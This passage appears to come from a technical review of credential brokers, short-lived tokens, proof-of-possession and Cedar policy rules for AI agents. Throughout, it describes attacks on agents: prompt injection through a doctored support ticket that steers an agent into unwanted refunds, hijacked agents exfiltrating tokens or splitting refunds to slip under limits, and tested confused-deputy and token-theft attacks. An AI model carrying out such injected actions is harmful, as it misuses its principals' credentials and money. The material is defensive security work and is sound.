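The systems differed only in the disclosure of HTTP keys, and that result mostly confirms the design. Prompts written to extract a key worked on an agent that held one and couldn't work on an agent that didn't. Typed operations are meant to prevent use outside the permitted scope, but the experiment doesn't show that they did, because no such attempt succeeded against the baselines either. A useful follow-up would include attacks that work when the agent has an ordinary proxy.

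The speed measurements are more informative. In 500 trials per system, a direct HTTP request took a median of 0.160 milliseconds, and the same request through CapSeal took 0.309. For SSH commands the medians were 7.470 and 7.678 milliseconds. An agent that made 300 HTTP calls in a row would wait about 45 milliseconds longer in total, while Maiti puts a single response from the model at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Hartman's objection about the extra hop therefore matters little when the broker is on the same machine, though a broker across a network would add more delay. Jin and colleagues also found CapSeal faster than two other systems that check an agent's actions, but they had rebuilt those systems from public descriptions, so the comparison shows little about the originals.

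### Sixteen probes of a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in an agent's environment could find a key that a broker was supposed to hide from it. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 on Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. The product gives the agent's code the names of connectors, each of which represents one outside service. A component that the code cannot reach adds the key, as an HTTP header, to requests for the service's declared address.

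Each experiment gave a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, access to one connector, either for GitHub or for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers set the expected result of each probe in advance. They also included positive and negative controls, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass any test that looked only for leaked keys.

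As a positive control, code in the sandbox requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub without supplying a key. GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added a valid credential. The request the code prepared had no authorization header, which indicates that the vault added the key after the code could no longer inspect the request.

For the negative controls, the code sent requests to three echo services, public websites that return a copy of whatever request they receive. None of the copies contained the key. The code also called OpenAI's API, which rejected the request as unauthenticated even while the GitHub connector was attached. The destination rule therefore held for every address the researchers tried.

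They also searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or matched a common token pattern, and none of 12 well-known locations for credential files existed. Programs on AWS and Google Cloud can get the machine's own credentials from internal addresses, but requests to those addresses timed out after six seconds.

The researchers counted 16 probes in seven control domains, and all 16 gave the expected result. Five probes covered the injection of the credential for its own host, and one covered an authorised call. Two probes went to each of the other five domains, which were environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other addresses, visibility of the credential to the code, and cloud credentials.

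The FRED connector, one of the two that Kenney and colleagues attached, failed, however. FRED expects its key as a URL parameter, but the vault had stored the key for use in an authorization header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. No secret leaked, and Kenney and colleagues present the failure as a safe one. They scored whether a connector worked separately from the security controls, so the security score of 16 out of 16 doesn't reflect the failure. It is a small example of the burden Hartman describes, since the broker has to follow each service's conventions. Agent Vault's placeholder swap would have handled FRED without special configuration, but with the looser matching described above.

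The FRED failure also weakens part of the security result. No authenticated call succeeded in that experiment, so its checks would have come back clean even if the vault had never supplied the key. The GitHub experiment repeated the checks on environment variables and echo services with a key that worked, but the 12 file locations were searched only in the FRED experiment.

The sixteen probes were a functional check of one product by its own developers, and Kenney and colleagues describe them in much the same way. They say the sample is too small to support a pass rate. They didn't test redirects, an attack on the configured service itself, or many requests at once, and their pattern search could miss a credential in an unfamiliar format. They think the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault. Until someone independent does that, the experiments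 show only that this vault kept a working GitHub key out of the places where the researchers looked.

### Every key in one place

The main objection to proxy injection is that the proxy holds all the keys. Hartman rates a compromise of the component that handles credentials as critical and calls that component the highest-value target in the architecture. His example of the danger is LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers and forwards their requests to those providers.

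On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Their code appears to have searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected machines.

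Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, attributes the attackers' success to LiteLLM's design, which kept many long-lived keys in one place with wide reach. LiteLLM's managers, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), instead believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software (*Security Townhall Updates*). The build process didn't require a specific version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could read the passwords for publishing new releases, which were stored there as environment variables.

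The malware then ran on any machine that installed the doctored packages, including machines that never served as a gateway, because some agent frameworks install LiteLLM automatically. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components. The case partly resembles the leaks from environment variables and settings files that brokers are meant to prevent, and an agent's machine that held only placeholders would have lost much less. But LiteLLM also reports that the malicious code was in the gateway's own server program, so a company that installed its gateway from PyPI during the attack could have lost every provider key it held there. The objection is sound, although this case supports it less clearly than Hartman implies.

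Encrypting the stored keys isn't an adequate reply, because the compromised program is the one that decrypts them. Posta (2026), in the second part of *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, asks how many of the stored credentials an attacker could read after taking full control of the program that stores them. In his company's gateway, the program encrypts each credential with its own data key and then encrypts each data key with a master key. How much the attacker can read depends on where the master key is and who may use it:

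| Master key | What the attacker can read | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the same cluster of machines, loaded into the program at startup | Every credential, even after leaving, with a copy of the database and the key | Replace every credential, with no log of what the attacker read |
| In AWS's key management service, which the program may use at any time | Every credential, one request at a time, while still inside | See the requests in a log and withdraw the permission |
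| In the same service, with a separate permission for each use | Only credentials for which a valid user request is under way | Stop the attack before it has reached most of the store |

Posta considers the first arrangement suitable only for a simple demonstration. The second gives the company an alarm and a way to cut off access, but he acknowledges that an attacker could work through the whole database before anyone responds.

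In the third arrangement, the program has no general permission to decrypt. For each request, it has to ask a second service for permission. That service holds no credentials and can't decrypt anything itself. It verifies Alice's login token with the company's login system and checks a single-use proof, valid for about 30 seconds, signed by the part of the gateway facing the agent. If both are valid, it issues a temporary permission that opens only records encrypted for Alice. An attacker who controlled only the storing program couldn't open Bob's records, but one who also controlled the second service would have the same access as in the second arrangement.

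Posta concludes that a compromised program can't decrypt the store in bulk. That seems right, but the program still handles each credential in readable form when a legitimate request needs it, so an attacker who stayed for a month could collect the token of everybody whose agent made a call that month. Posta describes the design of a product that his company sells and doesn't report an attack on it. He admits that the design adds latency, code and another component to protect.

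Hartman's own measures include running the credential-holding component without shell access, restricting its network connections, and erasing each credential from memory straight after use. He also recommends canary credentials, which are fake keys that no legitimate request would use, so any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. To address the route the attackers took into LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaff are moving to fixed versions of build tools, separate environments for each build step and short-lived publishing credentials. They also plan a waiting period before adopting new versions of outside packages.

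A broker can also fail through ordinary programming mistakes. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, extended Agent Vault to read keys from HashiCorp Vault. An AI agent wrote the code. After every meaningful change, Bhinder had it change a secret in a real HashiCorp Vault and check that the new value reached the broker. After the code passed, a panel of separate AI reviewers found a database error that would have stopped the service from starting. They also found that the program never checked an access token at startup, so a bad token would have failed silently later. Neither flaw would have exposed a key, but the tests missed both, even though the process was more careful than most internal tools get.

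Keys can be concentrated even without a broker. One `.bashrc` in Maiti's fleet held 12 of them, with no log of who had read it. A company that moves those keys into a broker can replace each one in a single place and see every use of it, but the broker becomes the most attractive target on its network. The move is worthwhile if the company guards the broker much better than it guarded the `.bashrc`, but not if the master key ends up in the same cluster as the database it protects.

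## Short-lived tokens tied to one agent and one task

A broker can keep the long-lived key and use it to create ("mint") a temporary token with narrower rights for the agent. The agent then calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't have to handle every request. This is Model B in Hartman's CB4A draft, and he recommends it wherever a service supports it. The agent again holds a credential an attacker can copy, but it stops working within seconds or minutes.

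### Identity without a stored password

Before issuing a token, the broker must identify the agent requesting it. If the agent proved its identity with a password, attackers would target the password instead, as they did with the application secrets in the Azure intrusions. CB4A relies on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard for identifying workloads (running programs), and on SPIRE, software that implements it.

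SPIRE identifies the machine a program is running on (node attestation) and the process on that machine that is asking for credentials (workload attestation). If both checks succeed, it issues a short-lived certificate or signed token called an SVID. In CB4A, the SVID contains an address-like name made of the company's domain, the user and the session, such as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/dana/4711`. The SVID lasts an hour by default. The agent can't renew it and has to go through attestation again to get another.

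Engineers designed SPIFFE for ordinary software, but it can also cover agents. *AI-Auth* (2026), another IETF draft, defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools. However, attestation only establishes which program is running. An agent following a malicious instruction in a support ticket is still the same program on the same machine, so it gets its SVID as usual.

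### One Slack message through CB4A

In Hartman's example, an agent needs to post a weekly summary in a company's #engineering Slack channel. The agent fills in a "task request envelope" naming the service, the action (`chat.postMessage`), the resource (#engineering), the scope (`channels:write`) and a lifetime of 60 seconds. It adds a reference to its SVID, a timestamp, a unique number and a short justification, then signs the whole envelope.

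The policy decision point checks the SVID and compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's past behaviour. It then approves the request, denies it or refers it to a person, and may narrow the scope. If it approves, it sends a signed decision to the credential delivery point, a separate component that fetches the long-lived credential from the vault, mints the 60-second token, and erases the credential from its memory. The agent posts its message directly to Slack. If it needs to post again after the token expires, it must go through attestation and submit a new request.

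Hartman separates the two components so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't gain the powers of the other. The decision point is probably easier to attack because it has to process envelopes that a hijacked agent may have written, but it has no access to credentials. The delivery point can reach the vault but accepts only signed decisions.

The separation protects the company less well if an attacker takes over the delivery point, because they could then fetch the long-lived credentials without any approval. An attacker who controlled the decision point could approve requests from any agent session they also controlled, but they would get only short-lived tokens, and no new ones after the company locked them out. Hartman acknowledges that the delivery point must hold a credential in memory while it mints a token, and he calls this risk irreducible for Model B.

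### The justification

The decision point must ignore the justification, which in Hartman's example is "Post weekly standup summary". The agent writes this text, so an attacker who steers the agent could try different wordings until one worked. CB4A only logs the justification, so that investigators can compare it with what the agent did.

Hartman rates the remaining risk as "none" for systems that follow the specification. This seems too generous. When the decision point refers a request to a person, that person sees the justification next to the agent's identity and the requested action, so a plausible lie could still persuade them to approve it, even though it can't affect the rules.

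The envelope also gives the ID of the user's original instruction, but the decision point doesn't use this either. It bases its decision on the agent's identity, the rules, the agent's usual behaviour and the level of approval required. A CB4A token is therefore tied to an agent session and an action, but only loosely to a task. An agent told to post a summary could get a token and post something else in the same channel. Hartman recommends monitoring for requests that don't fit the agent's task, but this detects misuse after the request and isn't part of the core version of CB4A.

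Silverlock ties access to the task more firmly. In his model, somebody defines a template for each kind of task in advance. A reconciliation job, for example, might be allowed to read three named tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the agent gets only the rights that are in the template and that both the agent service and the person who started the task already have. It can't get more rights without a newly authorized task. This should work well for a recurring job such as refunds, but a template is harder to write for an open-ended coding task because nobody knows in advance which files it will involve.

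### What the platforms can issue

The broker can get only the kinds of credentials that a service issues. On AWS, it asks the Security Token Service for a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives temporary access keys. It can choose how long the keys last and attach a session policy that narrows the role's permissions for that session. On GitHub, a company sets up a GitHub App, an identity for a program rather than a person, and installs it on its repositories. The broker can then generate short-lived installation tokens that work only for chosen repositories.

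Hartman lists equivalents for Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. For other services he suggests token exchange, an extension of OAuth, a widely used standard in which an authorization server issues access tokens to programs. He doesn't list a mechanism for Slack, the service in his example. If a service can't issue short-lived tokens, CB4A falls back on the proxy.

A service may also issue tokens that are short-lived but broader than the task requires. The envelope for the Slack message specifies the #engineering channel, but the scope, `channels:write`, doesn't. If Slack couldn't limit a token to one channel, the decision point would approve a message to #engineering, but the agent would receive a token that also worked in other channels. The broker couldn't stop a message to the wrong channel, because the agent calls Slack directly.

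The shop would have the same problem with refunds. A token that permits only refunds, for 60 seconds, is much safer than the shop's main key. But unless the payment company can write an order number and an amount into the token, an agent that believed the doctored ticket could make all twelve refunds within the minute. A proxy could check each refund against the order the customer complained about.

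### Comparing the three models

Hartman writes in his overview that under CB4A "the agent never holds real credentials". But he lists as a weakness of Model B, the recommended model, that the agent "holds a real (if temporary) credential in memory". His abstract is more accurate, since there he claims only that agents never hold real long-lived credentials. A company that adopted Model B based on the overview would get weaker isolation than it expected.

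| | Model A: proxy | Model B: minted token | Model C: real key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A session token that works only at the broker | A temporary credential for the service | The long-lived key |
| Route of each call | Through the broker | Straight to the service | Straight to the service |
| What the service must support | Nothing special | Short-lived tokens | Revoking keys |
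| Can the broker check each call? | Yes | No | No |
| How long a copied service credential works | The agent has none to copy | Until the token expires | Until revocation succeeds |

In Model B, agents can't get new tokens while the broker is down, so the broker is partly a single point of failure, although Hartman counts the proxy as one but not the broker. During an outage, an agent with a 60-second token would have to stop within a minute, whereas one with an hour-long token could probably finish its task. Shorter lifetimes therefore make the agent more dependent on the broker, and they also require more minting. With 60-second tokens, an agent working continuously on one service for an hour would need about 60 of them, though that is far less traffic than sending hundreds of calls through a proxy.

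Model C is the weakest of the three because it depends on revoking the key, and if revocation fails, the key stays live indefinitely. It also works badly for a key that several programs share, since revoking it after one agent's task would cut off the other programs.

### A one-year key and a 60-second token

Suppose an attacker copies a key that is valid for a year and a token that is valid for 60 seconds, each at a random moment in its lifetime. On average, half the lifetime remains, so the attacker has 182.5 days to use the key and 30 seconds to use the token, a window 525,600 times shorter.

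Most attackers don't use a credential immediately after copying it. If a credential has lifetime *T* and the attacker first tries it after a delay *d*, the probability that it still works is 1 − *d*/*T*, or zero once *d* exceeds *T*.

| Delay before first use | One-year key still works | 60-second token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 30 seconds | Almost 100% | 50% |
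| 5 minutes | Almost 100% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0% |
| 30 days | 91.8% | 0% |

A short lifetime is a very good defence against old copies of a token. Chat histories, logs and committed scripts keep credentials for weeks or years, but a 60-second token will almost always have expired by the time somebody finds it.

The one-year key is a realistic comparison. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, the training organisation Hartman lists as his affiliation, found that only 8% of organisations replace more than three quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days, and 59% replace less than half.

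A short lifetime gives less protection against a fast attacker. A program sending ten requests a second could make 300 in the 30 seconds that remain on average, and deleting a storage account may take only one. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to make the agent send out its token as soon as it arrived, leaving nearly the full 60 seconds. Somebody watching the agent's logs live would see each new token as the old one expired, and so would have a working token for as long as they kept watching.

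Expiry also ends access without anyone having to act. In the identity company Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* survey, 26% of companies said they could revoke a rogue AI agent's access within minutes, and 55% within hours. Okta sells tools for managing such access, but even if its figures are too pessimistic, few companies could revoke access before a 60-second token expires.

A revoked token may also keep working for a while because, as Hartman points out, services save the results of earlier checks and sometimes lose their network connections. He therefore treats very short lifetimes as the main control and revocation as a supplement. Cancelling a rogue agent's current token doesn't stop it from asking for another while its session is running, so the company also has to end the session or make the decision point refuse the request.

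### Binding the token to a key

An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, even if it is short-lived. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, addresses this with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties an OAuth token to a cryptographic key. CB4A uses DPoP for the tokens it issues.

The program that will use the token generates a private key and a matching public key. It signs its token request with the private key, and the authorization server issues a token tied to the public key. For each call to the service, the program signs a new proof with the private key. The proof contains the HTTP method (such as POST, used to submit data), the target address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the token. The service checks the signature, compares the method and address with the request it received, and confirms that the token is tied to that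 key pair.

A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof, so the service rejects the request even if the token hasn't expired. An agent has to show its token to every service it calls, and requiring proof also helps prevent a malicious service from using that token elsewhere.

The proof covers only the request's method and its address without query parameters. Fett and colleagues left out the rest because it is difficult to reduce HTTP messages to one standard form for signing. Silverlock notes that the proof therefore doesn't cover the request body or the arguments of a tool call. If the shop's payment API expects the order number and amount in the body, the proof for a $40 refund is also valid for a $4,000 refund.

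A thief who copied an entire request, including its proof, might be able to change the amount and resend it to the same address. The service can prevent this by accepting only recent proofs and rejecting any identifier it has already received. To keep the request from changing after approval, Silverlock recommends that the harness freeze the complete request, including its arguments, before asking for authorization, and then send exactly that version.

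The protection DPoP gives also depends on where the private key is kept. In Hartman's design the agent generates the key, and he acknowledges that an attacker who extracts both the key and the token defeats the protection. Silverlock has the harness hold the key and never give it to the model, so an injected instruction to print everything in the model's context wouldn't reveal it. That may not be enough for a coding agent with a shell, since a command might be able to read the harness's files or memory.

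An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal anything, because the harness signs the agent's calls. Fett and colleagues describe a similar case, in which malicious code runs inside a web application and uses the application's signing key. They see no feasible defence at this level apart from keeping such code out, and treat the problem as out of scope.

A company should also check which parts of CB4A it is getting. Hartman says developers must use DPoP, but he leaves it out of the core version, which he describes as a complete system. A company that built only the core version would give its agents ordinary bearer tokens. It would also have no proxy for services that can't mint tokens, because he puts that in the next tier too.

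### Recording who acts for whom

One agent often hands part of a job to another. Suppose Alice, who works at the shop, asks a planning agent to settle a complaint, and the planning agent passes the refund to a payments agent. The payment API should be able to determine that the payments agent is acting for Alice.

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines OAuth token exchange, which can carry this information. The payments agent sends the authorization server a subject token representing Alice and may add an actor token representing itself. It also names the service it will call and the scope it needs. The server checks the request and issues a new token, which can have a narrower scope and a shorter life. In the RFC's example, the new token lasts one minute.

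Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Alice, so the payment API can't detect that an agent is using the token. Under delegation, the token identifies Alice as the subject and the payments agent as the actor, in the `act` field. `act` fields can be nested, so the payments agent's entry can include the planning agent as an earlier actor. A company that wants to trace a refund to the agent that made it needs delegation, but the standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a delegation token.

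The nested record helps with investigations but provides little protection. The standard tells services to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It also doesn't require each agent in the chain to sign its own step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a delegation path across several exchanges. They propose six ways to do this, but their document is an IETF draft. In another IETF draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) proposes combining token exchange and proof of possession in one framework for agents, which Sweeney wrote in July that no existing specification did.

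If an agent asks for several scopes at several services in one token exchange request, it is asking for every scope at every service. An agent that needed to read orders and write refunds could end up with a token that also allowed it to write orders. Requesting a separate token for each service would be safer.

The other trap is that revoking Alice's original token doesn't generally revoke the tokens that agents have already obtained with it, so it again matters how long those tokens last. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorization server doesn't check which program is asking, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

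### Tokens that can only lose rights

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe a broker they built in about 160 lines of Python. It combines these ideas for agents that pass work to each other. When an agent delegates a subtask, the broker issues the receiving agent a new short-lived token with rights no wider than the first agent's. The token is tied to the receiving agent's workload identity, and only that agent may delegate it further. This comes close to Hardy's capability, since an agent can pass on only authority that it has. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, restrictions and holder, and whether it has been revoked.

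They compared the broker with a default runtime that they wrote to represent common practice. The default gives the main agent one broad bearer credential, the agent passes it unchanged to its subagents, and the model itself decides which actions are permissible. They ran four attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Misleads an agent into using its rights for the attacker's purpose | Succeeds | Blocked |
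| Token theft | Uses a stolen token from somewhere else | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Privilege escalation | Makes an agent use rights that its task doesn't require | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Compromised subagent | Takes over an agent that holds too many rights | Succeeds | Blocked |

The default runtime was almost certain to fail, because Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the attacker fully controls the model's output, and a runtime that lets the model decide what is permitted has no defence against that. The broker's result is more useful because it shows that a simple implementation of these checks can work. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove restrictions from a token or use one after its parent had been revoked, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.

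Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent is authorized but the use isn't intended. A broker that checks authority can stop this only if the unintended action is outside the rights delegated for the task. If the payments agent's token allowed refunds in general, the broker would let through a refund on the wrong order.

They also measured how far an attacker could get by taking over a subagent, using 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could perform all 8,100 with the broad credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average reflects how small the delegated tasks were, so a company that delegated broad tasks would get much less protection than the figure suggests. More generally, the attacker's reach depended on the task rather than on the size of the company's systems, so it wouldn't grow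 as the company added more tools.

One attack succeeded because the design accepts anyone who can present both a stolen token and the victim's workload identity. The protection against token theft is therefore only as good as the attestation behind that identity.

The tests left out much of a real deployment. A script acted as the agent, with no live model, and the broker checked abstract pairs of tools and resources rather than real API calls. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't added the broker to any existing agent framework or released its code. Their company, VotalAI, sells a related product. They report that each authorization took 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time, but running the broker on another machine would add network delay.

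Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four real systems. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, let out-of-scope tool calls through when they ran it with a scripted agent. They found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. For MCP, they read the specification, which includes short-lived tokens and restricts each token to one server, but companies may not follow it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication, so short-lived tokens would not protect those tools.

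### Access that outlasts the work

Surveys by security companies suggest that many agents keep their access long after a task ends. In a survey by Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some organisations remove access on a schedule, while others wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Agents may also inherit permissions that the person who started them has built up over years.

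In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organisations lacked viable alternatives to standing privileged access for agents and other non-human accounts. Delinea sells such an alternative, and respondents may not know every option their systems already offer. AWS and GitHub, for example, can issue short-lived credentials. The finding is better evidence of what companies have set up than of what is available to them.

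Arrakis Security, another vendor, analysed thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks, so its figures don't depend on self-reports. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Some may have been waiting for a quarterly job, but that wouldn't explain the 44% that hadn't run for 180 days. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their configurations. Its customers may not be typical of other companies.

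Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens would leave a dormant agent with no credentials worth stealing. But about a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company, through a web address that didn't verify the caller. If the broker's rules still allowed such an agent to get a token, the broker would issue a new one no matter who had started the agent. The company therefore also has to remove dormant agents' right to request tokens.

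## Writing the limits on an agent as policy code

A broker refuses a dormant agent's request for a token only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. The same goes for refunds, database queries and messages.

Many teams start with a list of the tools each agent may use. tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* explains that such a list can include the refund tool but can't set conditions on it, such as allowing refunds only for recent orders or small amounts. Developers then put those conditions into the code around each tool, and when a requirement changes six months later, nobody can find every copy.

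### Four inputs and one answer

A policy engine, the software that evaluates the rules, computes a function:

`decide(principal, action, resource, context) → allow or deny`

The principal is the person or program making the request. The action is the operation, which for an agent is usually the name of a tool. The resource is the thing the action affects, such as an order. The context holds whatever else the rules need, such as the arguments of the tool call and the current time.

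The policy engine always returns the same answer for the same inputs, and those inputs don't include the text of a support ticket. A malicious ticket can influence the decision only through values that the model copies into the tool call, such as an order number. The engine also stores nothing between requests, so a rule that depends on earlier steps works only if other software records those steps and adds them to the context.

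### One refund call, out and back

AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a refund to illustrate Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that checks agents' tool calls against written rules. The agent's call goes to a gateway, which enforces the rules. A login token sent with the call identifies the caller as `user-123`, with the username `refund-agent`. The call itself specifies the refund tool, order 12345 and an amount of 450.

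The gateway turns these into the four inputs. It takes the principal from the login token and attaches the token's other details, such as the username, as tags. The name of the tool becomes the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the tool's arguments go into the context. The gateway sends all this to the policy engine, which is the decision point. One rule permits `refund-agent` to make refunds below 500, so the engine returns "allow". The gateway then calls the refund tool and passes the result to the agent. For a refund of 750, no rule would have matched and the gateway would not have called the tool.

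The engine can also log each decision. tianpan.co recommends recording the caller, tool, arguments, rule version, decision and reason, and logging the model's own refusals separately. The customer reads "I can't help with that" whether the engine or the model refused, but only the engine's denials are evidence that the rule worked, because a model that refused one request might agree to a differently worded one.

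### What the agent receives after a denial

The simplest denial is a 403, the standard web response for a forbidden request. *Secure Agents*, a practitioner's post, warns that a model may mistake a 403 with no explanation for a system fault. The agent might then repeat the call or look for another tool that does the same thing.

When a denial includes a structured reason, the model can use it to plan another action. Windley's *Beyond Denial* (2026) demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which had to create a file containing "Hello World!". The rules permitted writing only under `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`, and forbade it in protected system directories such as `/etc`. The agent first proposed `/etc/demo-test.txt`. The enforcement point returned the denial as structured feedback, and the agent then successfully created `/tmp/demo-test.txt`.

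Windley then had the harness query the policy engine before the agent proposed anything. The harness supplied the principal and the action but left the file unknown. The engine applied the rules as far as it could, a technique called partial evaluation, and returned the remaining condition, which was that the path had to be under `/tmp` or `/var/tmp`. The harness added this condition to the system prompt, and the agent chose a permitted path on its first attempt. The engine still checked the actual call, so enforcement didn't depend on the model following the prompt. Windley expects this approach to reduce denials, but he describes one small task and gives no counts.

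Giving the reason for a denial can also help a hijacked agent. If it learns that the limit is $500, it might request two refunds of $320 instead of one of $640. Hiding the reason wouldn't prevent this for long, because the agent could find the limit by trying different amounts. Giving the reason therefore seems better, as long as somebody looks into repeated denials. tianpan.co suggests that a spike in denials means either a misconfigured agent or a real attempt to break the rules.

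### The refund rule in Cedar

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. In a typical refund rule from tianpan.co, the order must belong to the caller's tenant and be less than 30 days old, the amount must be under $500, and the caller must have the right to make refunds. A tenant is one of several customers who share a software system. If the shop's support software also serves other shops, each shop is a tenant and should not be able to refund another's orders.

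In Cedar, the rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Caller,
  action == Action::"refund_order",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  principal.rights.contains("refunds:write") &&
  resource.tenant == principal.tenant &&
  context.now < resource.placedAt.offset(duration("30d")) &&
  context.input.amount < 50000
};
```

The lines before `when` limit the rule to refund calls on orders. The conditions after `when` must all be true, because `&&` means "and". The date condition adds 30 days to the order time and checks that the result is still in the future. The amount is in whole cents because Cedar doesn't support floating-point numbers.

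The enforcement point gets the caller's tenant and rights from the login token. It looks up the order's tenant and date in the shop's database and takes the time from its own clock. The agent supplies only the order number and the amount.

Suppose the agent makes three requests for a caller at the shop who holds the refund right:

| Condition | $40 on order 1042 | $640 on order 1043 | $40 on order 2077 |
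|---|---|---|---|
| Caller holds `refunds:write` | True | True | True |
| Order belongs to the caller's tenant | True | True | False, it belongs to another shop |
| Order is under 30 days old | True, 12 days | True, 20 days | True, 3 days |
| Amount is below $500 | True | False | True |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

The broker would add the payment key to the first request and forward the refund. The enforcement point would block the other two. The rule would also block some of the twelve refunds in the doctored ticket, those on orders at least 30 days old, but it would still allow refunds on newer orders under $500.

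### Default deny and forbid

Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If no rule matches, it denies the request (default deny). The order of the rules does not affect the decision.

The $640 refund failed under default deny, because the only permit rule didn't match. This is safe but not very informative. No rule matched, so the engine had none to name as the reason. A forbid rule can fill this gap:

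```
@id("refund_limit")
@description("Refunds of $500 or more need a person")
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund_order",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount >= 50000 };
```

The enforcement point can now return the description to the agent. The forbid rule also protects the limit against later changes. If a colleague adds a permit rule that lets managers make refunds but forgets to limit the amount, the forbid rule will still block a manager's $640 refund. AWS recommends forbid rules for restrictions that nobody should override and for emergency shutdowns, such as stopping all refunds while engineers investigate an attack.

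A forbid rule can have an exception, which begins with `unless`. The exception limits when the rule applies but doesn't grant permission. Under "forbid refunds of $500 or more unless the caller is a manager", a manager still needs a matching permit rule, which a developer might overlook.

### Tests and automated analysis

Because the rules are code, engineers can test them. Each test is a request with an expected decision, and the company runs all the tests whenever somebody changes a rule. The three refunds in the table would be a reasonable start, but mistakes tend to occur at boundary values. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes one of its sample rules as limiting refunds to $500 or less, but the code requires an amount below 500. A test with a refund of exactly $500 would reveal the mismatch, because the rule would deny it.

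A test with a negative amount would reveal a flaw in the refund rule above, since −$40 is also below $500. Some payment systems might reject a negative refund, but the shop shouldn't rely on that. Adding `context.input.amount > 0` to the conditions would fix the flaw.

AgentCore also has a log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates live requests and records its decisions without enforcing them. A company can use it to see which legitimate refunds a new rule would block before enforcing the rule.

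Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of. Cedar also comes with an analysis tool, which AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. The tool converts rules into logical formulas and uses automated reasoning to check them for every possible request. AWS gives examples of four problems it can find:

- **A rule that can never match.** One permit rule requires the customer tier to be both Gold and Platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
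- **A rule that always matches.** Another allows a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which is true of any quantity.
- **Rules that cancel each other.** A permit rule allows refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permit rule therefore has no effect.
- **A change that loosens a rule by accident.** A discount rule excluded limited-edition products. An editor added a second condition to the exclusion, so that it applied only to orders of more than 200 units. This looks stricter but allows more, such as an order for 73 limited-edition items.

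To find the last problem, the tool compares the two versions of the rules and checks whether the new version allows any request that the old version denies. If it does, the new version is more permissive for that action. This check is useful in a review because a reviewer can approve a one-line change without noticing its effect.

The analysis can't determine what the company wanted. If an engineer typed an extra zero and set the refund limit at $5,000, the rule would still be consistent. Comparing the rule with its previous version would flag the higher limit as more permissive, but a new rule has no previous version, so nobody would get a warning.

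### The same rule in Rego

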